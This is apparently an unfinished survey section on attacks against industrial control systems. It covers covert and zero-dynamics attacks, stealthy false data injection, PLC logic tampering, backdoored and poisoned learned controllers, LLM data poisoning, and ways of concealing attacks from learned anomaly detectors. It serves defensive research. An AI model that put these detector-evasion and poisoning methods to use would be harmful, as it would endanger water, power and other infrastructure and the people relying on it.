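A covert attack hides the attacker's own effect on the plant. The idea is Smith's, and Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as a replay attack with feedback. The attacker adds a signal to the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate what that signal does to the readings, and subtracts exactly that amount. If P is a linear plant, u the controller's command and b the attacker's addition, the controller receives

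P(u + b) − Pb = Pu

which is what it would have received with no attacker present.

If the attacker adds 5 litres a second to the tank's pump flow, the water rises by half a millimetre every second. The attacker subtracts this rise from the level reading, so the controller keeps receiving a level of two metres and commanding 20 litres a second while the pump delivers 25. After fifty minutes the true level is 3.5 metres and the float switch cuts the power.

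In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker alters only commands, and every sensor reads correctly. For example, two tanks might be joined by a transfer pump, with one sensor that measures their combined volume. If the attacker pumps water from the first tank into the second, the total stays the same while the second tank fills to overflowing. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes such attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors based on output residuals, because they exploit changes in the plant's state that do not appear in its output.

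Pasqualetti and colleagues give a test for whether a plant has such movements. In its ordinary form, an undetectable attack exists exactly when some number s, some non-zero state x and some attack direction g satisfy

(sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0

where B and D now describe the actuators and sensors the attacker can reach. The first equation means that the attack can drive the plant along the direction x at exponential rate s. The second means that the sensors register none of it. For the two tanks, A is zero because nothing moves by itself, B is (−1, 1) because the pump takes from one tank and gives to the other, C is (1, 1) because the sensor adds the volumes, and D is zero. The choice x = (−1, 1) and g = s satisfies both equations for any s. A level sensor on each tank would remove the solution.

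### What no monitor can detect

Pasqualetti and colleagues define an attack as undetectable when it produces the same readings as an unattacked plant that started from some other state. This definition covers every detector of a given class, so a better algorithm using the same data and model cannot detect such an attack.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three classes of monitor, including static and dynamic ones. A static monitor, such as the grid's residual test, checks the readings from one instant. It cannot detect any attack on the process itself, and it misses false readings of the form Hc. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant changes over time, so an attacker must keep the false readings plausible at every moment. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) finds that dynamic detectors are stronger for power grids too, possibly with fewer meters. Some attacks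 still go undetected. In simulation, Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed one that destabilised a power system with three generators, and another that stole water from a reservoir in a standard model of a water network.

Their third class, active monitors, injects signals such as watermarks but has the same worst-case limits as dynamic monitors. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the response to the attack and the response to everything else, including the watermark, so an attacker can cancel the response to the attack and leave the watermark's response intact. During a covert attack on the tank, a secret burst of pumping used as a watermark still raises the displayed level by 30 millimetres at the right time, because the attacker cancels only the effect of the extra 5 litres a second. Watermarks therefore do not detect covert or zero-dynamics attacks, though they do expose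 replay, which Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude is not a worst-case attack.

### What changes when the controller is learned

If an attack does not alter the readings that reach the controller, the controller issues the same commands it would have issued without the attack. This holds whether the controller is a proportional rule, a neural network or a language model that chooses setpoints, because the argument does not depend on the controller's equations. The derivation for false data injection against a state estimator is simpler because it does not include a controller.

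| Attack or defence | What the derivation uses | With a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| False data against the estimator | Meters and network model | Still stealthy |
| Covert attack | Linear plant model, access to commands and readings | Still stealthy |
| Zero-dynamics attack | Plant, sensors and reachable actuators | Still stealthy |
| Replay against a residual test | Plant, filter and control gain L | Needs a new stability argument |
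| Watermark tuning | Plant, filter, L and the cost of control | Needs new tuning |

The attack remains stealthy when a neural network replaces the tank's proportional rule, but the damage has to be worked out again. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that the effect of a false estimate depends on how the application uses it. A neural network has no single gain from which to calculate that effect.

Replay attacks are harder to analyze when a learned policy replaces the gain L. If the policy computes its commands from the readings alone, with no randomness or memory, replayed readings reproduce the recorded commands. The commands then cancel when the two runs are compared, and the gap between the filter's estimates follows dₖ₊₁ = A(I − KC)dₖ. Engineers choose K so that this gap shrinks, so the replay goes unnoticed whatever the policy has learned. If the policy instead uses the filter's estimate,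 the analyst must show that two runs fed the same readings converge, because training does not guarantee it.

A language model can issue commands that differ from those in the recording if its tokens are sampled at random or its prompt includes the time and the maintenance log. Mathematically, this difference acts as an accidental watermark, provided the detector knows which commands the model issued. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a model that returns the same setpoint every hour adds no variation, and nobody has chosen the size of the variation to give a known detection rate.

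Deliberate watermarks remain possible, but the usual designs balance detection against a performance formula for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the standard combination of a Kalman filter and a fixed gain. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the watermark from delayed state estimates, which ties it even more closely to LQG control. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) may be the most adaptable starting point, because its method learns a good signal while the system runs, without knowing the system's parameters in advance. The method is supported by numerical examples and would need to be extended to controllers that respond nonlinearly to the watermark.

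### Nonlinear grids and out-of-date knowledge

Real grids are not linear, and Liu, Ning and Reiter warn that attacks built on the DC model may have limited effect on large ones. In the full AC model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. Basumallik (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems*, gives the corresponding attack:

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

At the false state x̂ + c, the residual is z + a − h(x̂ + c) = z − h(x̂), the same as before the attack. The estimator minimizes the residual, so it should find a fit at least this good if it converges properly. The attacker needs to know more than under the DC model, where H was enough, because the AC attack also depends on the current estimate x̂.

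A model that includes the motion of the generators restricts the attacker further. Alalem Albustami and colleagues simulated attacks on a 39-bus grid in which the false state had to satisfy the power flow equations and avoid triggering the detectors. They report that the coupling between generators and network significantly limits how far an attacker can move the estimate unnoticed. Covert attacks are also harder on a nonlinear plant. If the tank's pump is already at its limit of 50 litres a second, adding 5 to the command has no effect, and an attacker who subtracts the expected rise anyway produces a false reading that a monitor could detect.

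An attack based on outdated knowledge of the grid can be detected even if the grid is linear. Suppose a second circuit enters service in the triangle and doubles the third row of H to (2, −2). The matching attack is now (0, 0.2, −0.4). An attacker who still adds (0, 0.2, −0.2) leaves a residual of size 0.067 and a test statistic of about 11, which sets off the alarm.

Partial knowledge may be enough, however. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) cites earlier work in which an attacker needed only the impedances of the lines along a cut that divides the network in two. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) distinguishes attacks built from the network's topology from "blind" attacks, which are built from data and don't require knowing the topology.

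### Attacks learned from recorded readings

Blind attacks work because normal readings reveal the structure of H. An attacker who records the triangle's meters for a day will find that, apart from noise, the third reading equals the first minus the second, and that relationship is enough to choose (0, 0.2, −0.2).

Without noise, every possible set of readings lies in the space spanned by the columns of the measurement matrix H. An attacker can estimate a basis U of that space from past readings and use it in place of H. Kim and colleagues prove that an unobservable attack exists exactly when deleting the rows of U for the attacker's meters leaves too little information to determine the state. The theorem covers only the linear case, but in simulations, attacks built from U also worked well on 14-bus and 118-bus grids with nonlinear equations. They also describe a framing attack, in which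 the attacker sets off the alarm on purpose and causes the software to discard uncompromised meters as faulty.

These results make the historian, the database of past measurements, more important to keep secret than the network diagram. The residual test accepts any physically possible state, including one the grid has never been in, but a learned detector can flag readings that are consistent but unusual for the grid. In simulations reported in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), detectors trained on attacks of the form Hc scored at least 0.96 on attacks of that form, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

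Attackers can also train neural networks to produce false readings that resemble normal operation. In the same simulations, three kinds of network did this, and the residual test caught at most 5% of their false readings, roughly its false-alarm rate on unaltered data. One of the learned detectors, also a neural network, detected none of the false readings on either test grid.

The forged readings lacked most of the random meter noise found in genuine ones, though. The networks learned to minimise squared error, which for random noise means predicting its average. On the 14-bus grid, the median test statistic was 40.2 for genuine readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for forged ones. An alarm that sounds only for large residuals doesn't detect this difference. Liu, Wu and Liu added a second threshold to flag unusually small residuals and caught 89 to 99% of the forgeries, with false alarms on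 about 4% of genuine readings.

The lower threshold takes little computation and needs no examples of attacks, but detection fell to 70% in a test with correlated meter noise. Liu, Wu and Liu did not consider attackers who adapt to the new threshold. The lower threshold would also miss the original 2011 attack, which adds Hc to genuine readings and so keeps their noise.

In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) tested a wider range of generators to give detectors better training data. All 20 models evaded the residual test at least 86.6% of the time on a simulated 14-bus network, and evasion fell measurably when parts of H were withheld. On a 30-bus network, an attempt to impose physical constraints on rescaled data backfired, cutting evasion from about 55% to under 2%. A final correction step then raised it to 100%.

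That last figure is less alarming than it looks because the correction requires the whole of H. It replaces each generated attack with the nearest vector of the form Hc, which passes the residual test by the 2011 theorem. The experiment shows how to produce realistic training attacks when the defender supplies the network model. An attacker without that model could not apply the correction and would depend on what they could infer from the recorded readings.

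## The assumption that the control logic is fixed

Work on conventional control systems assumes that the control logic is fixed, and engineers who use that word usually mean four things at once:

- the program does not change without someone noticing;
- the same input gives the same output;
- an engineer can read the program and work out what it will do;
- someone can check it against a specification, such as "never run the pump when the level is above 3.5 metres".

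A short ladder-logic program for the water tank normally has all four properties, so there was little reason to distinguish them. A learned component can have some and lack others. Opacity and retraining are therefore different problems, since a neural network whose training has ended can stay unchanged for years and give identical answers to identical readings, yet no engineer can read it.

| Property | PLC program | Frozen neural controller | Controller that keeps learning | Hosted language model |
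|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unnoticed change | Usually, if the owner checks both program and firmware | Usually, with the same checks | No, it changes by design | The owner cannot check |
| Same input, same output | Yes | Yes | Only between updates | Not reliably |
| An engineer can read it | Yes | No | At most the update rule | No |
| Checkable against a specification | Often | For small networks and simple rules | Only if someone rechecks each version | By testing only |

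A PLC gives the same output for the same input, provided the input includes everything the program has stored, and the same goes for a neural controller with memory. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that each pass through a PLC program also uses stored state and operator settings. The tank's PLC, for example, will command a different flow at the same water level if an operator has moved the setpoint.

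### PLC programs were never permanently fixed

PLCs were invented so that engineers could change a plant's control logic without rewiring a panel of relays. The first was the Modicon 084 of 1968. In *SoK*, López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) review 133 papers on PLC security containing 119 attacks and 70 defences. Many of the attacks alter the control logic or the firmware underneath it.

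Manufacturers set a procedure for changing the control logic. Before engineers can load a new program into a running PLC, they have to switch it from run mode to stop and then to program mode. On some models, a physical key in the chassis overrides any attempt to do this through software. Some Siemens and Rockwell models can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, so that changes can be detected.

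Attackers have found ways around these measures. López-Morales and colleagues describe an attack by Kalle and colleagues that inserts malicious logic and then answers the engineering workstation with recorded traffic from the original program, so an engineer who checks the PLC sees the old code. Another attack, called Harvey, modifies the firmware, which sits between the program and the physical inputs and outputs, so the pump can receive different commands even though the program is unchanged. Attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running, would address both problems, but at most four of the 70 defences attempt it.

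Adaptive control is an older, legitimate exception. If the tank's pump wears until it delivers nine-tenths of the commanded flow, the water settles about 7 centimetres low under the proportional rule. An adaptive controller would estimate the ratio of delivered to commanded flow from changes in the water level and divide each command by that estimate. The logic changes while the plant runs, but an engineer can read the update rule and limit the one number it adjusts. If the limits are 0.8 and 1, an attacker who falsifies readings from a tank with a healthy pump can raise the water by at most about 13 centimetres through this estimate, by driving it down to 0.8.

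The assumption was therefore always too strong for conventional plants. A weaker version was still useful, because the program changed only at distinct points in time and engineers could read it once they had the real program. Adaptive controllers no longer changed only at distinct points, but they still had the readable rule and the limit.

### A frozen network can hide a backdoor

The tank's proportional rule, including the pump's limits, happens to be a very small neural network:

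pump flow = 50 − 30 × max(0, level − 1) + 30 × max(0, level − 8/3)

This network is small enough to understand from its formula. Each "max" term is a common type of unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Below 1 metre both units are off and the pump runs at 50 litres a second. Between 1 and 2.67 metres the pump rate follows the familiar slope, and above that the two terms cancel and the pump stops.

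Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, studied a controller that nobody could read in this way. It had two layers of 256 units, with 65,536 connection weights between those layers alone. It drove one autonomous car among 21 vehicles on a simulated 230-metre ring road. Human drivers on such a ring produce waves of braking, and the trained controller smoothed them out.

The attack gave this controller a backdoor, meaning learned behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The researchers planted it by retraining the network on genuine driving data mixed with malicious examples. This differs from an adversarial perturbation, which is a small input change that makes an untampered model err. The trigger was a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, which the driver in front could produce by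 slowing down. One version of the backdoor made the car brake hard and restart the traffic waves, and the other made it accelerate into the vehicle ahead.

The backdoored controllers lost at most 1% of their cumulative reward when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed an ordinary performance test. Once triggered, the crash version of the attack succeeded in all 20 simulated traffic set-ups. Filtering the training data for outliers would not have helped much, because the triggers were well within the range of the genuine data. On a standard measure of distance from that data, 99% of genuine samples lay within 27, and the centres of the two triggers lay at about 15 and 9.

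These results come from old traffic simulations on a small network. The attacker also needs access to the training process and a way to produce the trigger later. Producing the trigger is easier for a driver on a public road than for someone outside a refinery. Plant detectors face a related threat. López-Morales and colleagues list a 2023 attack by Walita, Erba and colleagues that uses a backdoor to hide intrusions from one kind of learned detector.

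Freezing the network does not protect against a backdoor that is already in it. The model file never changes and the same readings always produce the same command, so the readings that make up the trigger still produce the attacker's command.

### Authentic files, poisoned model

Retraining creates a different vulnerability. Suppose the water company replaces the tank's rule with a model and refits it every month to the historian's records of level and pump flow. An attacker adds 0.1 metres to each level reading on its way to the historian. The controller still receives the correct reading, so the tank behaves normally all month.

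When the true level is L, the historian stores s = L + 0.1. The pump flow recorded beside it is

20 + 30 × (2 − L) = 20 + 30 × (2.1 − s)

The fitting software finds the rule on the right. After the update, the model holds the water at 2.1 metres even though its sensor is accurate. The next month's records come from a tank held at 2.1 metres, and if the attacker is still adding 0.1, the next model's target is 2.2 metres. After fifteen updates the target reaches 3.5 metres, the height of the float switch.

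Unlike the attack on live readings described earlier, this one persists after the attacker stops. If the attacker leaves after the first month, the second model learns from accurate records of a tank that now stands at 2.1 metres, and copies the error. In practice an operator would notice the level rising, because everybody at the site knows it should be two metres. Operators of a distillation column with many interacting readings may have no such familiar number to check against.

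Nobody has forged a file. The historian stored what it received, the fitting software ran as its developers wrote it, and the model file is exactly what that software produced, so a hash check on any of them passes.

A hash still shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded. That was enough for a PLC program because an engineer had read the program first, so a matching hash meant that the reviewed logic was still in place. No one has read a learned model in this way, so a match shows only that the model is unchanged, including any flaws it had at release. A mismatch is also less informative, because every legitimate retraining changes the hash.

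### Experiments on poisoned control data

The earliest analysis of this attack on control design is probably Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*. Their main target is virtual reference feedback tuning, which computes a controller directly from a recorded experiment. The engineer records commands u and the resulting outputs y, and specifies how the finished loop should respond. The method then works backwards to the targets that would have produced y if the loop already responded that way. Subtracting y from those targets gives the errors the controller would have seen. Finally the method chooses parameters θ so that the controller, given those errors, would have issued the recorded commands as nearly as possible:

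θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu

Each column of Φ is the response of one term of the controller to the errors. Ordinary least squares fits the controller's parameters to the stored commands, so an attacker who adds a vector a to those commands changes the parameters by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀa. Russo and Proutiere prove that, under a mild condition on the data, an attacker who can add a large enough vector can give the controller any parameters.

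A simulation tested smaller changes on a standard benchmark, a flexible mechanical transmission, with 512 recorded data points. The simulated attacker knew the design method and could see the data but did not know the plant. When the experiment used a random test signal, changing the commands by 20% of their overall size and the measurements by 5.7% of theirs made 88.9% of 512 loops unstable. Halving the change to the commands still left 75.2% unstable. Random noise, by comparison, barely affected performance.

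When the attacker altered only the measurements, at most 0.2% of loops became unstable. Russo and Proutiere therefore suggest that strict checks on the recorded commands could limit the damage. Such checks would be convenient because the commands come from the plant's own controller and a second copy is easy to keep. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the simulated attacker was trying to make the controller fit the clean data badly, and instability was a side effect. With a simpler test signal, the share of unstable loops fell from 47.1% to 1.6% as the changes to the measurements grew. An attacker aiming directly for instability might cause it more often.

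Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, repeated the test on a validated digital replica of a building in Stockholm, again in simulation. Subtle changes to the data also significantly worsened the controller's performance there.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes an attack that works without knowledge of how the engineer will compute the controller. The attacker alters stored data from an experiment on the plant, using a mathematical construction that guarantees the resulting controller will destabilise the real system. The false data are hard to detect because they remain consistent with a possible trajectory.

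A version of this for the tank would shrink every recorded movement of the level to a twelfth of its size. The records would then fit an ordinary tank of 120 square metres instead of 10. An engineer designing for that tank would raise the gain from 30 to 360 to get the same response. If the controller updates once a minute, any deviation in the real tank's level would change sign and grow by 16% at each update. The pump's limits would stop the growth within a few centimetres, but the pump would still swing between zero and about 40 litres a second every minute.

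*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) considers a defender who screens the data before using them. The attacker computes a transformation in advance and applies it to readings as they arrive. The chosen anomaly score stays exactly the same, but the resulting loop can become badly unstable. This attacker knows the true model of the plant, which Russo and Proutiere did not require, but controls only the sensor channel. Protecting the record of commands may therefore be a weaker defence than the 2021 simulations suggested.

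Detectors learn from the same records as controllers. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), many plants build or refresh detectors from historian logs before deployment, but most research on poisoning industrial detectors concerns models that learn continuously. If an attacker's activity gets into the logs used for training, the next detector may treat it as normal.

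### Hosted language models change without the plant's involvement

A plant that uses a hosted language model sends text over a network and receives text back. The vendor holds the model and can replace it, change the standing instructions added to each request, or run the same model at lower numerical precision to save money. The plant has no copy of the model file, so it cannot use a hash to check whether the model has changed.

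Such updates can break software even when they improve the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A person would easily delete the marks, but in the tank example, a setpoint request in an unexpected format might fail, leaving the overnight target in force through the morning peak.

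An unchanged model can give different answers to identical requests even with random sampling turned off, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 when it subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ before adding 1. A server that processes many customers' requests together may vary the order of its additions. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may differ.

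Language models can carry backdoors as well, and their training data come largely from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, and that nearly the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching a model to send a plausible but harmful setpoint may take more documents.

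### Freezing versions and tracing data

The simplest way to restore the first property is to stop the model from learning in service. The plant trains a model, tests it, freezes it and treats any replacement as a new program. Certification of a particular version depends on the same arrangement. For a language model, this means using a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter, or running a model with downloadable weights on the plant's own computers. The first option works only if the vendor keeps its promise, and only until the vendor retires the version.

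A frozen model becomes less accurate as its plant changes, a problem ladder logic mostly avoids. Pumps wear, catalysts age and customers change their habits, so the relationships the model learned gradually stop holding. Engineers call this drift, a word they also use for changes in the model itself. Retraining corrects the mismatch but exposes the model to poisoned data again. Operators have to choose how often to accept that exposure, and their choice will differ between a slow water network and a chemical process whose feedstock changes weekly.

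Data provenance reduces the exposure. The plant records where each training value came from, when, and through which systems, ideally with a cryptographic signature. Signing the tank's readings at the sensor makes the shift detectable, whereas signing them at the historian certifies the shifted values. A miscalibrated sensor will still sign wrong values.

Physical checks on the data catch only some attacks. A simple comparison with the pumped volume exposes the shrunken movements, provided someone knows the tank's area. A constant shift of 0.1 metres passes this check because it doesn't affect the changes in level. Only a second source for the level itself, such as the PLC's own log, would reveal the shift.

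### Retesting and its blind spot

Before releasing a retrained model, engineers can run it on a fixed set of situations and compare its commands with those of an earlier version. For the tank, the first poisoned model commands 3 litres a second more than the original at every level within the pump's range. Each later poisoned model adds another 3 litres a second, so a test that compares each model with its predecessor and tolerates a difference of 5 would pass fifteen updates in a row. With the same tolerance, a comparison with the original would catch the second update, which differs by 6.

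Retesting also works on hosted models, as long as the plant repeats the tests regularly and not only when the vendor announces a change. Retesting is much weaker against backdoors. If a backdoor is triggered in one millionth of the situations a controller could meet, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

### What formal verification can cover

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a range instead of testing samples. PLC researchers have long used it on written code. López-Morales and colleagues describe McLaughlin and colleagues' Trusted Safety Verifier, which sits in front of the PLC and verifies new control logic before it runs.

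The two-unit network for the tank shows how the same idea works on a neural controller. Take the rule "the pump is off whenever the level is between 3 and 4 metres". Everywhere in that range both units are on, so the network reduces to

50 − 30 × (level − 1) + 30 × (level − 8/3) = 0

This proves the rule for all the levels in the range at once. In a larger ReLU network, the verifier has to consider which units are on and which are off, because the network is a different straight-line formula for each combination. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers rule out most of them in bulk, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The paper nevertheless verified rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, for which 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰.

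Later tools handle much larger networks, but they mainly check a narrower property, whether the output stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. Checking rules that cover a wide operating range is better suited to controllers with a few inputs and some hundreds of units, and many plant controllers could be that small.

Verification could catch the *Stop-and-Go* backdoor that causes a crash but would probably miss the one that causes congestion. A rule such as "do not accelerate when closing fast on a vehicle less than three metres ahead" excludes the crash, whatever the trigger. The congestion attack only makes the car brake at an ordinary distance, which breaks no obvious safety rule. To exclude it, engineers would have to specify good driving in general, and they turned to learning partly because they could not do that.

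A proof about the controller's output also has to be combined with a model of the plant before it can establish anything about the water level. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) note in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that simulations never match reality perfectly. For example, if the tank's pump sticks on, it will keep running even when the network correctly commands it to stop.

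A proof about a controller that keeps learning covers only the version that was verified, so each update requires a new proof. Hosted language models cannot be verified this way. Their billions of parameters are an obstacle, but the more basic problems are that the plant does not have the weights and that nobody knows how to write a specification covering every maintenance log and operator request the model might receive.

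## The assumption that small input errors have small effects

A proportional rule limits the damage that a slightly wrong sensor can do. Engineers often write such a rule as u = −Kx, where x is how far the measurements are from their targets, u is the correction to the command and K is the gain. A sensor error d changes the command by −Kd, and therefore

|change in command| ≤ |K| × |d|

With a gain of 2, an error of 0.01 changes the command by at most 0.02. This limit is the same at every operating point, so engineers can calculate it from just the gain and the accuracy of the sensor.

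With several sensors, K is a matrix, the size |d| of an error is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and |K| is the largest factor by which K can magnify an error. Suppose a controller multiplies each of 100 readings by 0.1 and adds the results, and every reading is wrong by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the command typically changes by about 0.01. An attacker who gives all the errors the same sign changes the command by 0.1, ten times as much. An error chosen this way is called an adversarial perturbation. The bound already covers it, because |K| is 1 and |d| is 0.1, which allows a change of up to 0.1.

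### A bound for neural networks

For a neural network f, the equivalent of the gain is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. In a linear rule, L is simply |K|. In a ReLU network, engineers can compute an upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest magnification factors, or norms, of the successive layers, because a ReLU unit never magnifies a difference.

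The two-unit network that reproduces the tank's proportional rule shows how loose this limit can be. Its first layer copies the level to both units and has a norm of √2. Its second layer multiplies the units' outputs by −30 and 30 and has a norm of 30√2. The product gives a limit of 60 litres a second per metre, but the pump command never changes by more than 30. The limit is too high because multiplying the norms does not account for the two units cancelling each other when both are on.

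This slack tends to multiply with depth. If a network has five layers of weights, each with a norm of 3, the bound is 3⁵ = 243, which allows an input error of 0.01 to change the output by up to 2.43. If the output is a valve position between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative, because the position can't change by more than 1 anyway. Tighter bounds exist, but computing them requires working out which units can be on together, which is also the difficulty that limits formal verification.

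Some learned controllers have no finite Lipschitz constant. A controller that picks from a list of actions, such as switching a device on or off, can jump from one action to another after an arbitrarily small change in its input. Engineers can still bound how much an input error changes the score that the network gives each action. If every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, no error smaller than m/(2L) changes the choice. With L = 10 and m = 0.4, the controller tolerates any error smaller than 0.02. For a language model that reads measurements as text, the meaning of a small error is unclear, since 1.99 and 2.00 are close in value but share no digits.

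### Conventional trips also jump

The assumption has never held for the trips, alarms and on-off valves in conventional plants. The tank's float switch, for example, leaves the pump on at a water level of 3.499 metres and cuts its power at 3.501. If the pump is at full speed, this two-millimetre rise reduces the flow from 50 litres a second to zero.

But an engineer chose the 3.5-metre threshold, wrote it down and set it well above the normal level, beyond the reach of ordinary errors. If the pump kept switching on and off near the threshold, the engineer could require the water to fall to 3.3 metres before the pump restarted. Nobody chose the steep regions of a neural network or has a list of them. Searching for them by testing every combination of ten values for each of 51 inputs would take 10⁵¹ tests.

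Attackers and testers therefore both search for steep regions by following the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. Training software already computes gradients, so the search needs little extra work.

### An attack on a learned voltage controller

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulated distribution grid with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller adjusts inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The simulated attacker could falsify the voltage readings and had a full copy of the controller's neural network (white-box access).

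The simpler of two attacks takes a single step. It pushes each reading up or down by as much as a limit δ, according to the sign of the gradient, to steer the controller toward the action it scores worst. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

s ← Π(s + α × sign(gradient))

Here s is the set of false readings and α is the step size. If a reading is more than δ from its true value, the operation Π moves it back to that limit.

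Over 50 simulated days, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under the one-step attack and 5,437 under projected gradient descent (PGD). The direction of the errors mattered more than their total size, since PGD caused more violations even though only 44% of its false readings reached the limit, compared with 92% for the one-step attack.

Chung and Zhang then included attacks in the training of new controllers, a defence called adversarial training. A controller trained against PGD had no violations under either attack. A controller trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under PGD.

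These errors were not small, though. The limit δ was 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the nominal voltage, so a false reading could be wrong by up to twice the permitted voltage deviation. The false voltages also did not have to satisfy the power-flow equations, so a grid's residual test might have rejected some of them. The defence is probably less effective than it looks. The original controller broke the voltage limits 650 times without any attack, so some of the improvement may come from better training in general. Chung and Zhang also tested the defence only at the δ used in training.

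### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

Researchers have studied learned detectors on real equipment, mostly at two testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant, and Water Distribution (WADI) supplies water to consumer tanks. The SWaT dataset records 51 sensors and actuators every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

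A common kind of detector predicts the next readings from recent ones and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much for too long. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on one such detector using SWaT data. The attacker was an insider with white-box access to the detector's neural network and control of the data passing between the instruments and the PLCs. Changing the sensor readings by 1% reduced the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 52.38%, about the same as random guessing. Changing them by 10% and also falsifying the pump and valve states reduced accuracy to 28.84%.

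The drop in accuracy includes both missed attacks and false alarms, because the researchers perturbed normal data too. They used recorded data and did not test whether an attacker could damage the plant while evading detection.

An attacker with a copy of the detector may not need gradients. In one attack described in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the attacker runs the copy and reports its prediction as the next reading. If the detector predicts a tank level of 2.00 metres, the attacker sends 2.00, and the difference between prediction and reading is zero whatever the real level. Sensors the attacker does not control can still set off the alarm, so a slower optimisation adjusts the false readings to prevent this. The SWaT detector in this study flagged about 82% of the attack data before the concealment. According to *Out of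 Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), the attacker could hide real attacks by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) compared attackers with different levels of access, using WADI and a simulated water network called BATADAL. Their main target was an autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to reproduce normal readings but reproduces abnormal ones badly.

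The white-box attacker repeatedly finds the reading that the detector reproduces worst and tries other values from that reading's normal range. The black-box attacker, who has no copy of the detector, trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall, so lower numbers mean better concealment.

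| Attacker's access and method | BATADAL (simulated) | WADI (testbed data) |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, white box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, black box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's sensors, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC's sensors, white box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's sensors, black box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| As above, but unable to read other sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

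Replaying recorded readings hides an attack very well when the attacker controls every sensor. In WADI, an attacker who replayed only one PLC's sensors hid almost nothing, because the recorded readings conflicted with the live ones. On the simulated network, the result depended on which sensors the attacker replayed. Replaying one PLC's sensors helped hide the attack, but in another test, partial replay triggered more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 readings.

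Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on WADI. It caught four of five manipulations of the plant, but none when the researchers altered the sensor readings with either the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings, which arrived every ten seconds. This live test is better evidence than an attack on recorded data, although the attacker could change every sensor reading and the interception was only simulated.

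Simpler learned detectors can be easier to fool. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four published detectors that do not use deep learning, and three of them missed crude forgeries. Even a forged sensor reading that never changed could reduce recall to zero, although a person watching the screen would have noticed it.

### Why methods for images work less well on plants

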